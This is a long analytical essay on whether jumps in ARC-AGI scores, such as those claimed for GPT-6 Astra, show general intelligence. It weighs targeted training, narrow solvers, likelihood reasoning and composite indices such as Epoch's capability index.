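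### A step change or the arrival of AGI

ARC Prize called Astra a "noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities" and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Kamradt gave stronger praise in a comment for OpenAI's launch announcement, calling Astra "the best model we've ever tested".

Some of the foundation's earlier statements are hard to reconcile with this caution. ARC Prize had written that "we can declare the arrival of AGI" once an artificial system matches the learning efficiency of humans. *ARC-AGI-3* defines beating the test as reaching human-level action efficiency on games the system has not seen before, and Astra did so. The positions are consistent only because the foundation's fuller definition of AGI covers any skill a human can acquire, whereas Astra matched people at one kind of small game. The shorter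 statement leaves out that scope, which made it easy to read more into a result like Astra's.

The foundation is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. Neither is easy for ordinary people, so a test of them would no longer measure the residual gap as the foundation first defined it. An AI system's failure on such a test would also be much weaker evidence that it lacks general intelligence.

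OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was less cautious than ARC Prize. At the launch briefing on 3 September, he said that people looking back might date the creation of AGI to about this time, and added, "I think it might be about this model". Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* also quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there". *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman left users to decide whether Astra met the definition of AGI.

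Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI made no formal claim of this kind in its launch materials. The company's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". No score on ARC-AGI-3 could show that a system meets this definition, because the benchmark's games contain no economically valuable work. Brockman may have had other evidence in mind, but in that case his belief is little guide to what these tests can prove.

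On 6 September, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". He had a commercial interest in the claim, since OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell processors (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of such claims, objected within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat" (quoted in Forrester, *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*).

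Marcus was right about the missing definition, and Huang's record is another reason to give the post little weight. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* counts the post as his second such declaration of the year and reports that he had earlier cited the popularity of AI agents. Push to Talk noted that he was already saying "we've achieved AGI" when no leading model could score even 1% on ARC-AGI-3, so the later jump in scores can't have been his reason for the claim.

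Forrester, a research and advisory firm, takes a position between Brockman's and ARC Prize's, holding that AGI is here but "just barely competent". In August 2025 it published three criteria (self-learning, collaboration and tool-building), and it judges that Astra barely meets two of them. Forrester's standard is low, because its first stage of AGI requires a system to work effectively only within a specific domain and under close supervision, far less than the ability to acquire any human skill. Its evidence for tool-building is the code libraries that Astra wrote while playing. ARC Prize observed these in a separate trial with a harness called PRO-LONG, which let Astra run its own code, and neither official score comes from that trial.

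Forrester also accuses independent critics of moving the goalposts. It says Marcus helped develop one definition of AGI, then shifted the debate to a bet with ten requirements, several of which seem to Forrester more like superintelligence. The accusation doesn't apply to ARC Prize, which took its position on what a near-perfect score would prove before any model came close to one.

### How far a jump should move belief

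A jump in scores can be good evidence of wider progress without proving it, and probability theory gives a way to work out how good. Start with the odds that someone would give, before seeing the score, that a new model has made a broad gain in learning unfamiliar things. Then:

> odds after the jump = odds before × (chance of the jump with a broad gain ÷ chance of the same jump without one)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Even a large jump is strong evidence of a broad gain only if the jump would have been unlikely without one.

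Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose someone thinks there is one chance in three of a broad gain, which is odds of 1 to 2, and that a broad gain would produce a jump like Astra's 80% of the time. What they should believe afterwards depends on how likely they think the jump was without one:

| Chance of the jump without a broad gain (invented) | Likelihood ratio | Odds after the jump | Probability of a broad gain |
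|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 20% | 4 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 60% | 1.33 | 2 to 3 | 40% |

The score is the same in every row. Someone who thinks almost nothing except a broad gain could have produced it ends up nearly convinced that there was one, while someone who thinks better memory settings or practice on similar games could easily have produced it stays close to the original 33%.

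By the same formula, failing a test can be stronger evidence than passing it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AGI would pass a test 98% of the time and a lesser system would pass it half the time. A failure then divides the odds that a system is an AGI by 25, while a pass roughly doubles them.

Some explanations for Astra's score that don't involve a broad gain are easier to dismiss than others. OpenAI's experiment with Sol's settings shows that a score can triple with no change in the model, but Astra also beat Sol by 55 points when neither kept its private reasoning. Blind trial and error would have taken far more moves than Astra used. Training on similar games is harder to rule out. ARC Prize makes its hidden games unlike the public ones, and Kamradt says the foundation always asks developers whether and how they have trained on ARC tasks, but this check depends on developers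 answering fully.

How surprising the jump was also depends on what someone believed about the test. Before Astra, Donkers gave his personal view that he expected only a system from "a completely new paradigm" to saturate the games. He doubted that a big laboratory could do it with money and computing power. OpenAI then did it with a model that, Fried reports, came from the company's largest training run. Anyone who shared Donkers's expectation now has to accept either that large models have acquired a kind of learning he thought beyond them, or that the games never required it. Astra's score fits both explanations, so choosing between them requires evidence from outside the test.

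Even if there is good reason to believe that a gain is broad, its size remains uncertain. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 72.6% and Sol 65.7% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, with Astra taking about 40 minutes per task instead of 75. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra ranked significantly lower than Sol on GDPval-AA v2, which covers workplace tasks in 44 occupations. So a 55-point rise on the games accompanied a seven-point rise on one practical test and a fall in rank on another. Larger practical gains may still follow, as ARC Prize believes they did after jumps on earlier versions of the benchmark.

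## The view that scores can rise without wider capability

People who doubt that higher scores mean wider capability argue that developers who know what a test looks like can prepare a system for it, so a better score may show only how well they prepared. For example, nobody outside OpenAI can rule out that the company trained GPT-6 Astra on games like those in ARC-AGI-3. The doubt is older than ARC-AGI. Since the 1960s, researchers have built machines that did well on a reasoning test and could do nothing else.

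### Two tests that machines solved earlier

In the early 1960s Thomas Evans, a doctoral student at MIT, wrote a program called ANALOGY. It answered picture questions from intelligence tests, of the form "A is to B as C is to which of these five figures?" Suppose A shows a triangle inside a square, B shows the triangle to the left of the square, and C shows a circle inside a diamond. The right answer shows the circle to the left of the diamond.

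Evans typed in each drawing as a list of points, lines and curves. The program separated the drawing into shapes and worked out how they related, for instance whether one lay inside or above another, or was a rotated or enlarged copy of it. It then wrote rules that would turn A into B. It loosened those rules until they also turned C into one of the five answers, and chose the answer that needed the least loosening.

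ANALOGY couldn't process a picture, solve a verbal analogy, or use a relation that Evans hadn't programmed. Much of its success came from Evans's insight that a short list of spatial relations covers most questions of this type. Its score therefore didn't indicate what else a computer of that time could do.

Machine learning later made it possible to pass without such a list. In 2019, Chi Zhang and colleagues published RAVEN, a set of 70,000 computer-generated problems in the style of Raven's Progressive Matrices. Each problem shows a three-by-three array with the last panel missing and offers eight choices for it. Researchers trained neural networks on tens of thousands of these problems, and within a year one called CoPINet scored about 91%, compared with 84% for people.

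Sheng Hu and colleagues then found a flaw, which they described in *Stratified Rule-Aware Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2021). RAVEN's software made each wrong answer by changing one attribute of the right one. If the right answer is a large black circle, the wrong ones might be:

- a small and a medium black circle
- a large grey and a large white circle
- a large black square, triangle and hexagon

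Six of the eight choices are large, six are black and five are circles. Anyone who picks the most common size, colour and shape gets the right answer without looking at the problem. Hu and colleagues trained a network on the choices alone, and it scored over 90%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. When they rebuilt the wrong answers so that counting attributes no longer helped, that network's accuracy fell to about chance and CoPINet's fell below 50%.

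This shortcut doesn't work on ARC-AGI, because the solver has to draw the answer rather than choose from a list. Evans's method still can. The winner of the first public contest on ARC-AGI-1, in 2020, wrote 142 grid operations by hand and had a computer try combinations of them until one reproduced the examples. This solved about 20% of the hidden tasks at a time when GPT-3 solved none. The ARC Prize Foundation later found that the contest's entries, using methods that relied mostly on searching through combinations, had together solved 49%.

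### How small networks solve the grid puzzles

More recent specialised solvers learn their rules instead of having a programmer write them. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which Guan Wang and colleagues released in 2025, has 27 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the number in commercial language models. Its designers credited its results to a structure loosely modelled on the brain, in which one part plans slowly and another works out details quickly.

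ARC Prize tested HRM on hidden tasks, where it scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. It then changed the system piece by piece to find out what produced the score, and published the results as *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). An ordinary network of the same size came within about five points of HRM, so the brain-like structure mattered little. Much of the benefit came from a loop in which the network revises its own draft answer.

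The way HRM learns a puzzle mattered even more. Its designers give every puzzle a label and train the network on hundreds of rotated and recoloured copies of that puzzle's examples, so that it associates the label with a way of transforming grids. At test time it receives only the label and the test grid, whereas a person sees the examples and the test grid together. When ARC Prize retrained HRM on only the examples belonging to the puzzles it would face, it still scored 31% on the public evaluation set, compared with 41% after the full training. HRM therefore kept about three-quarters of its score without training on any other puzzles, because it had mostly learned particular puzzles and little about puzzles in general.

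The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) simplified this design to a single network about a quarter of the size, yet it scored higher than HRM on ARC-AGI-1. *ARC Prize 2025* describes TRM as storing a current answer and a separate working state. TRM updates the working state several times, using the question and the current answer, before each revision of the answer. The gain came from a better procedure for this kind of problem and brought no new ability on other kinds.

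CompressARC relies least on outside training. Isaac Liao and Albert Gu based it on the principle that the best explanation of some data is the one that allows the shortest complete description. A description of the earlier frame-filling puzzle could list all 25 input cells and all 25 output cells for each example. It is shorter to list only the inputs and state once that the stray cell's colour fills the frame, because that rule produces every output.

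CompressARC uses a very small network instead of a stated rule. Training reduces the combined amount of information needed to specify the description and to correct its mistakes on the known grids. The network isn't given the test output, so training doesn't penalize what it produces there, and that output becomes the answer. The method uses ordinary gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to the parameters, instead of searching through possible programs.

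CompressARC learns each puzzle from scratch, so it can't have memorised the answers. Its designers did give it useful prior knowledge by building in the fact that rotating a puzzle or swapping its colours doesn't change its logic. By Chollet's definition, it is a remarkably efficient learner within its scope of coloured-grid puzzles, but that efficiency is not evidence of how it would learn anything else.

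### Test-time training and artificial puzzles

The strongest contest entries combine large amounts of advance practice with learning on the spot. Their central technique, test-time training, usually works like this:

1. The team trains a network on many grid puzzles before the contest.
2. When a new puzzle arrives, the program makes extra practice from its few examples, for instance by rotating them, recolouring them, or hiding one and asking the network to reconstruct it.
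3. The program adjusts the network's parameters on this practice for a short time.
4. The network proposes several answers, and the program keeps those that hold up best, for instance when it rotates or recolours the puzzle.

*ARC Prize 2025* reports that this technique produced the top scores in both the 2024 and 2025 contests. NVARC, the 2025 winner, improved the previous winners' system and combined it with components based on TRM (ARC Prize, 2025). Nvidia, whose employees made up the team, reports that the main network had about four billion parameters. Most of the improvement over the earlier system came from better practice material, since the team used other AI models to write large numbers of new puzzles.

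The teams that ranked below NVARC used different methods. The ARChitects came second with a network that fills in hidden cells and then revises its own output. MindsAI came third, scoring 12.64% with a carefully tuned system that trained on altered copies of each puzzle and combined many answers.

| System | Parameters | What it learns from | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | Examples from the test puzzles and other puzzles, with altered copies | 32% | 2% |
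| TRM | 7 million | Much the same material as HRM | 45% | 8% |
| CompressARC | 76,000 | One puzzle at a time | 20–34% | 4% |
| NVARC | about 4 billion (main network) | Artificial puzzles, then each new puzzle's examples | not given | 24% |

The scores come from different sets of tasks, so small differences between systems mean little. The fall in scores from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 is too large to explain that way. Even the two small networks that did best on ARC-AGI-2 scored at most about a fifth of what they had scored on ARC-AGI-1, although both tests use coloured grids and assume the same basic knowledge.

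The scores of general-purpose models fell just as steeply at first. A few months after o3's jump on ARC-AGI-1, the best commercial models scored only about 3% on ARC-AGI-2, though later ones scored above 90%. A low first score on a harder version can therefore come from a specialised solver or from a general model that isn't yet good enough.

These systems show that a program can solve a substantial share of ARC-AGI-1 with almost none of the abilities that people mean by general intelligence, so even a score of 45% does not prove that a program has those abilities.

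### Practice on a large scale

Large AI companies can spend far more money on the same methods of targeted training, which means training on material made to resemble a particular benchmark. They also have a reason to do it. *ARC Prize 2025* notes that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all reported ARC-AGI results in the documents accompanying their models in 2025, so a good score had become part of presenting a new product.

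ARC Prize's hidden tasks stop a model from repeating published answers. They offer less protection against a developer who trains a model on everything a hidden task might contain. As an invented example, suppose puzzle designers draw on 100 basic operations, such as filling a space or reflecting a shape, and each puzzle applies three of them in order. There are then one million possible sequences (100 × 100 × 100). A company could generate practice puzzles for every sequence, so each hidden puzzle would show the model a new picture but require a procedure it had already practised.

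The same plan fails if each puzzle applies five operations, because there are ten billion possible sequences. The model would have to combine what it had practised in ways it had never seen. This may be one reason the small networks did so badly on ARC-AGI-2, whose designers deliberately made solvers apply several rules in succession.

In Chollet's formula, practice of this kind should lower a system's measured intelligence. It adds to the system's experience and reduces the generalisation difficulty of the hidden tasks by making them less different from the practice tasks. The leaderboard records skill and price per task, but ARC Prize can't correct the scores for practice because it doesn't know what the companies trained on.

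The foundation believes that something like this has happened. *ARC Prize 2025* calls it a new form of overfitting. Overfitting usually means that a model memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. In the new form, which the report calls "knowledge-dependent overfitting", a reasoning model succeeds on new tasks because they are so similar to public ones that its knowledge of the public ones carries over. The risk is greatest when designers draw the public and hidden tasks from the same pool.

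ARC Prize's main evidence comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model. When ARC Prize tests a language model, it sends the grids as rows of digits, without mentioning ARC or colours. But while working on a puzzle, the model wrote "Target is Green (3)" and referred to magenta as 6. ARC-AGI's public materials use those colours to display the two digits, so the model had recognised the format from the numbers alone.

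The observation is good evidence that Google's training data contained ARC material. It is much weaker evidence that Google set out to raise the score. The public tasks have been online since 2019, so anyone who collects text and code from the web will pick up copies, along with papers that explain the colours. The observation also does not show how much the familiarity helped. ARC Prize wrote that it did not know whether the overfitting was deliberate or how much it contributed to scores.

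The length of a model's reasoning doesn't prove whether the model remembered a puzzle, either. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning and Deep Think used 138,000. Gemini 3 Pro may have remembered the puzzle or one like it, but the puzzle may also have been easy, and Deep Think may have checked its answer far more than it needed to.

By January 2026, the foundation thought further gains on the puzzles would prove little. It judged in *ARC Prize 2025* that engineering had become the main obstacle to accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, while efficiency still required new scientific ideas. The best verified score on ARC-AGI-2 was then 54%, and it passed 90% by July. By the foundation's assessment, that rise needed no scientific breakthrough. The fall in costs is harder for a sceptic to dismiss, because efficiency is where the foundation said new ideas were missing.

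### Skill in the surrounding software

Developers can also put task-specific skill into the software around a model. Poetiq's program, which lifted Gemini 3 Pro to 54% on ARC-AGI-2, reportedly produced similar gains with Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 a task. ARC Prize said the programs of this type it had seen were specific to one domain. They repeatedly check and revise the model's proposals, which works well on grid puzzles because the examples show at once whether a proposed rule is wrong. The model also needs enough knowledge of the domain to make useful proposals.

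The clearest case among the games is the Duke University harness, which raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but did not raise it on another game. Its developers had found an approach that suited one game, much as Evans had found relations that suited one kind of question.

ARC Prize excludes such harnesses from its official results, so they can't explain Astra's scores or why those scores differ between the two official harnesses.

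### An index with more private questions

If preparing for public questions inflates scores, private questions should lower some models' scores more than others'. A change to a well-known ranking seemed to offer a way to test this. Artificial Analysis (2026), which ranks language models by a weighted average of several benchmarks, announced in September that it was adding private test sets "to prevent gaming". Its index covers office work, programming, science and general knowledge, and doesn't include ARC-AGI.

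Artificial Analysis made the change in stages. Version 4.2 added AA-Briefcase, a private set of office projects. Version 4.3 followed three days later and brought forward more of the changes planned for version 5, which the company announced on 27 October. According to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, evaluations with private test sets or hidden answers now made up 60% of the index's weight.

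The change widened the gap between the leading model and the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) from three points on version 4.3 to twelve on version 5. On version 5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, though Moonshot hadn't yet released Kimi's parameters. Among models people could already download, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 tied for the best score at 32, below even Claude Haiku 5.5 at 36.

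IT之家 concluded that the new version had squeezed out scores that developers had gained by optimising for public questions. That may be part of the explanation, but the version history published by Artificial Analysis shows that privacy was only one of several changes:

| Test in version 5 | Weight | Change from version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | new to the index |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | new to the index |
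| HLE-Diamond | 10% | new; takes the place of Humanity's Last Exam |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | replaces an earlier version |
| AA-Omniscience | 15% | revised |
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | same weight |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | same weight |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | same weight |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | weight halved |

The first four rows make up half the index. A model could lose ground because its developer had trained it on the old questions, or because it was worse at the new kinds of work. AA-Briefcase and AutomationBench-AA, which both use private tasks, already made up 20% of version 4.3.

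The individual results make the privacy explanation look even weaker. IT之家 names HLE-Diamond as one of the two tests with the most obvious gaps between open and closed models. Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it and Kimi 37%, but Artificial Analysis lists the test as not private, so secrecy can't explain the 31-point difference. Kimi scored highest of all models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beat Google's Gemini 4 Argon on the new programming test, with 28% to 25.7%. On 28 October, Artificial Analysis reported that a newly tested model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had taken first place overall.

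A cleaner test would vary only whether the problems are public. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote about a thousand new problems to match the style and difficulty of a popular public benchmark. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems, while many leading models lost very little. Preparation had inflated some scores, but by far too little to explain a rise from near zero to near the maximum.

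Even a clean result of this kind would reveal only part of what worries sceptics about ARC-AGI. New problems in the same style expose a model that has memorised the old ones, but not one that has practised the style, because that practice helps equally with old and new problems.

### Whether general models passed in the same way

A specialised solver such as CompressARC proves that a test can be passed without wider capability, but not that a general-purpose model passed it that way. A pocket calculator can multiply without any wider grasp of mathematics, but this doesn't prove that mathematicians lack one. Similarly, a large language model that solves the same tasks as CompressARC may be using abilities that it also uses to write software.

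This reply limits what the sceptic's examples can establish, but they are still relevant. In the previous section's probability calculation, a jump in scores is weaker evidence of a broad gain the more likely the jump would have been without one. Each narrow solver raises that likelihood somewhat. How much depends on whether the model's developer prepared it in a similar way, and nobody outside the companies knows this for the leading commercial models.

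Some evidence suggests that familiarity with ARC-AGI was not enough by itself to raise scores. The public tasks had been online for about five years when GPT-4o scored 5% on ARC-AGI-1. If reading the tasks and discussions of them were enough, scores should have risen gradually as successive models trained on more of the web. They stayed low until developers trained models to reason at length. ARC Prize therefore holds that overfitting helped, but that reasoning models also made real progress because they could adapt what they knew to somewhat different tasks.

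The narrow solvers also scored much lower. NVARC reached 24% on ARC-AGI-2, while GPT-6.2 later reached 95.8%. However, NVARC had to work within the contest's small computing budget, so the gap favours the general models less than it seems to. Nobody has shown how well NVARC's method would do with a large company's resources. If a company applied that method to its main model, the result would be a general-purpose system with one specially trained skill, and comparing it with small networks would not reveal that training.

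The most direct test would be to train the same model twice, once with the usual data and once without grid puzzles or similar games. Suppose, with invented scores, that the first copy solves 90% of the hidden tasks. If the second solves 85%, the practice added five points, but if it solves 30%, practice accounted for most of the result. ARC Prize could run a small version of this test on HRM because the designers had published the system. Only the developer of a commercial model can run it on that model, though using a smaller model trained the same way would reduce the cost.

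Outsiders can test whether a model relies on familiarity with ARC-AGI by changing how the tasks look while leaving the rules intact. Gemini associated 3 with green, so a tester could shuffle the digits, replace them with unfamiliar symbols, or describe each grid as a list of objects. A model that relies on familiarity should lose many points, and one that works out each rule afresh should lose few. Unfamiliar symbols might also make the grids harder for a language model to read, so the test needs a control, such as asking the model to copy or describe the altered grids. Testers can also examine the rules that models state, since some correct answers rest on a shortcut.

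ARC-AGI-3 is a harder test because it changes the format from puzzles to games. GPT-5.6 had solved more than 90% of the tasks in both sets of puzzles, yet it scored under 8% on the games. A sceptic would expect roughly this result if the puzzle scores came from practice with grids, but the official harness also held the model back. Two months later, Astra did far better, even without retained reasoning. By then developers had been able to study the 25 public games for more than five months, so the rise could have come from either targeted training or a broad improvement.

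This is why first scores on an unseen format are more informative. If a model does well on the day its developers first learn what the test looks like, they can't have trained it for that test. If every new format starts near zero and scores rise only after examples appear, targeted training becomes more likely, although better models released in the meantime would produce the same pattern. To tell these explanations apart, testers could keep a second new format secret and give it to the old and new models on the same day. If the gain is broad, the newer model should clearly lead on both formats.

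Practice can also produce broad gains. Training a model on thousands of varied games might make it better at exploring unfamiliar software, just as practice in programming may improve reasoning elsewhere. Evidence that a model was trained for ARC-AGI would therefore make its score less informative, but would not prove that its other abilities hadn't improved. The only way to check is to measure those abilities with tests that the same training could not have targeted.

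## The view that only what many tests share can forecast capability

A model's score on one test depends partly on things that have little to do with its wider ability, such as practice on similar tasks or the software around it. People who hold a third view therefore treat each score as a noisy measure of a general factor, the single statistical dimension that accounts for most of the shared variation in scores across many tests. They would base forecasts on that factor.

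The argument for this view begins with the fact that averaging many tests reduces error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each test measures a model's general capability with a typical error of eight points, and that the errors on different tests are unrelated. Scores that are too high and too low partly cancel, so averaging divides the typical error by the square root of the number of tests. The average of 16 tests then has a typical error of only two points. On this view, a forecaster should give little weight to a jump on ARC-AGI alone and wait to see whether the average moves.

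Averaging cancels errors only if they differ from test to test. A developer who prepares a model for all 16 tests also raises its average. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress and publishes such an index, accepts that this preparation can make the index overestimate some models.

### From a table of scores to a general factor

Here are invented scores for five models on three tests:

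| Model | Arithmetic | Reading | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| B | 20% | 30% | 5% |
| C | 30% | 60% | 15% |
| D | 40% | 50% | 25% |
| E | 50% | 70% | 20% |

A correlation matrix lists how closely each pair of tests agrees about the models, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none:

| | Arithmetic | Reading | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
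| Reading | 0.8 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Programming | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1 |

The correlations between the tests are all positive, so a model that does well on one test tends to do well on the others. Psychologists call this pattern a positive manifold, and Charles Spearman reported it in people in 1904.

Principal component analysis condenses the scores further. It first rescales the tests so that each contributes one unit of variance (a measure of how much the models differ). It then finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most across models, called the first principal component. In the example, the weights are nearly equal, at 0.59, 0.57 and 0.57, and the component accounts for 2.53 of the three units of variance, or 84%. With three unrelated tests, it would account for only about a third. Model A has the lowest arithmetic score but scores higher than model B on the component because B did worse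 than A on both other tests.

Factor analysis is a related method for separating what the tests share from what is specific to each. The two methods produce somewhat different percentages from the same scores, so figures from different studies are only roughly comparable.

Neither method can explain why scores on the tests correlate. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes a general factor that summarises correlations from one that causes them. The first component in the example might only summarise them, just as a country's average income summarises its people's incomes without causing them.

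### How much the tests share

Scores on different tests correlate more strongly among language models than among people. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, compared 591 models on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and everyday reasoning. They started with 3,862 models and removed near-copies to avoid counting the same result repeatedly. All correlations between tests were positive and averaged 0.73, while the usual average for people is 0.45 to 0.50. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in people.

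The choice of tests probably inflated these figures. Three of the tests combined questions on subjects such as law, medicine and marketing from one large exam, and their correlations with one another were 0.98 or 0.99, so they were practically one test counted three times. The lowest correlation, 0.35, was between two sets of elementary mathematics questions, which suggests that shorter tests were much noisier. Ilić and Gignac declined to call their factor artificial general intelligence because no test required spatial reasoning. They also left open whether the factor reflected intelligence or accumulated achievement.

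Epoch AI found similar agreement on newer benchmarks. Across 17 of them, the median correlation between models' rankings on two benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (The analysis notes swap the last two figures and give the number of benchmarks as 15.) Subject matter therefore made only a modest difference, which fits the third view. But some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common.

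The agreement may have weakened since models learned to reason at length. Krakauer analysed four tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming separately for each period of model development:

| Period | Models | Variance in the first component |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

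The last period includes OpenAI's o1, a forerunner of o3. Krakauer suggests that a second dimension emerged then, separating models that search deeply from models that recall widely, but warns that four models are too few to confirm it. Four models can differ in at most three independent directions, so the first component would explain at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random. The fall appears only when the periods are analysed separately. When Krakauer added the models one by one to a growing sample, the first component's share of the variance stayed above 90%.

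Krakauer's other evidence of hidden specialisation is weaker than it looks. After the first component is removed from the five tests, seven of the ten correlations between them are negative, and the mean of all ten is −0.24. But the tests had almost equal weights in that component, so each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero, and a model above zero on one test has to be below zero on others. That alone produces a mean correlation of about −0.25 when the remaining scores vary by similar amounts across tests. The correlations that stayed positive are more interesting, including those between competition mathematics and graduate science and between school arithmetic and programming.

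If a new dimension of ability emerged, it might first appear on just one or two tests, and anyone who relies on the average could miss it. ARC-AGI-1 scores stayed low for years while scores on other tests rose, then jumped with o3. An index that combines dozens of tests would have diluted that jump and treated much of it as noise.

### How Epoch AI estimates its index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model one capability score, estimated from dozens of benchmarks. Developers and testers run each model on a different selection of benchmarks, so a simple average wouldn't be a fair comparison. Epoch instead uses item response theory, which exam boards developed to compare students who sat different papers. Suppose model P scores 80% on an easy test and 20% on a hard one, while model Q takes only the hard test and scores 60%. P's results show how the two tests compare in difficulty,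 so Q should beat P on the easy test too.

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a benchmark depends on three numbers:

> expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

If a model's capability equals a test's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises as capability passes that point. Epoch estimates capability, difficulty and slope together by searching for the combinations that best fit the scores it has. This gives a range of plausible capabilities for each model, and Epoch publishes the mean of that range. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. It doesn't use release dates, computing power or developers' names.

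Two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, show what the slope does. WeirdML is a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and the ARC-AGI figures appear to refer to the first version. Epoch gives the first three rows, and the last two follow from its formula:

| Model's ECI | Expected ARC-AGI score (slope 0.21) | Expected WeirdML score (slope 0.08) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 25% | 39% |
| 145 | 48% | 49% |
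| 150 | 72% | 59% |
| 160 | 96% | 76% |
| 170 | 99% | 88% |

A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, compared with about 35 on WeirdML. A steady gain in capability therefore raises scores faster on ARC-AGI than on WeirdML, which explains part of ARC-AGI-1's dramatic rise.

A steep test is also informative over only a narrow range. Epoch assumes that scores scatter most around 50% and less near either end. If the typical scatter at 50% is ten percentage points, Epoch's formulas imply that an ARC-AGI score can estimate a model's ECI to within about two ECI points when it is near 145, but only to within about 13 when it is near 170. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 ECI points apart. Combining tests of different difficulty avoids this problem, because some of them are always in their useful range.

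Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Before fitting, Epoch rescales multiple-choice scores so that guessing gives zero, corrects for known errors in the questions, and takes each model's best result across settings. It includes a model only if at least four of its rescaled benchmark scores are between 10% and 90%, but then uses the model's other scores too.

The ECI is calculated partly from ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 scores, so any close agreement between ARC-AGI-2 and the index is partly a result of how the index is made. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between the ECI and the benchmarks that go into it, and notes that this is to be expected. The ECI also includes practical tests, such as GDPval, which covers office work, and time horizons from the research organisation METR, which measure how long a task a model can complete. Its agreement with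 those tests is therefore no more independent than its agreement with ARC-AGI-2.

ARC-AGI-3 is not an input to the ECI, so comparing the two is less circular. But the two earlier versions still influence the index, and models rank similarly on all three. An independent comparison would require Epoch to refit the ECI without any version of ARC-AGI.

### Abilities that rise at the same time

Two abilities can correlate strongly even if neither has anything to do with the other. Imagine that every AI company has one team working on chess and another on translation. The teams share nothing, but both improve their product every year. The following scores are invented:

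| Model | Year | Chess | Translation | Chess minus trend | Translation minus trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 25 | 18 | +5 | −2 |
| Q | 2 | 35 | 46 | −5 | +6 |
| R | 3 | 55 | 54 | −5 | −6 |
| S | 4 | 85 | 82 | +5 | +2 |

The raw scores correlate at 0.96. Both abilities follow a trend of 20 points a year, from 20 in the first year to 80 in the fourth. Date adjustment subtracts that trend, and the last two columns show whether each model was better or worse than the trend for its release date. The correlation between those columns is exactly zero, so knowing that a model was unusually good at chess for its year would not help predict whether it was also unusually good at translation.

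A forecaster can predict the trend from release dates alone, so a benchmark adds information only if its scores still agree with other tests after adjusting for release date. This adjustment matters most when the models span many years, as in METR's time horizon data, which Epoch AI notes runs from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025.

However, the adjustment can remove too much. If one real ability drives every score and grows steadily, subtracting the trend removes most of that ability's growth. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, makes this point about his own method, because later models also have better data, algorithms and training. The adjusted result tests whether models from the same period differ in general ability, but does not explain why models improved over time.

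Zhu used a snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from July 2026. It covered 421 configurations (a model at one reasoning setting is one configuration) on twelve benchmarks, but only 96 had all twelve scores, and his main results rest on those. A model's position on the largest factor was closely tied to its release date, which accounted for about half the variation, with an R² of 0.505. (R² is the share of variation that a predictor explains.)

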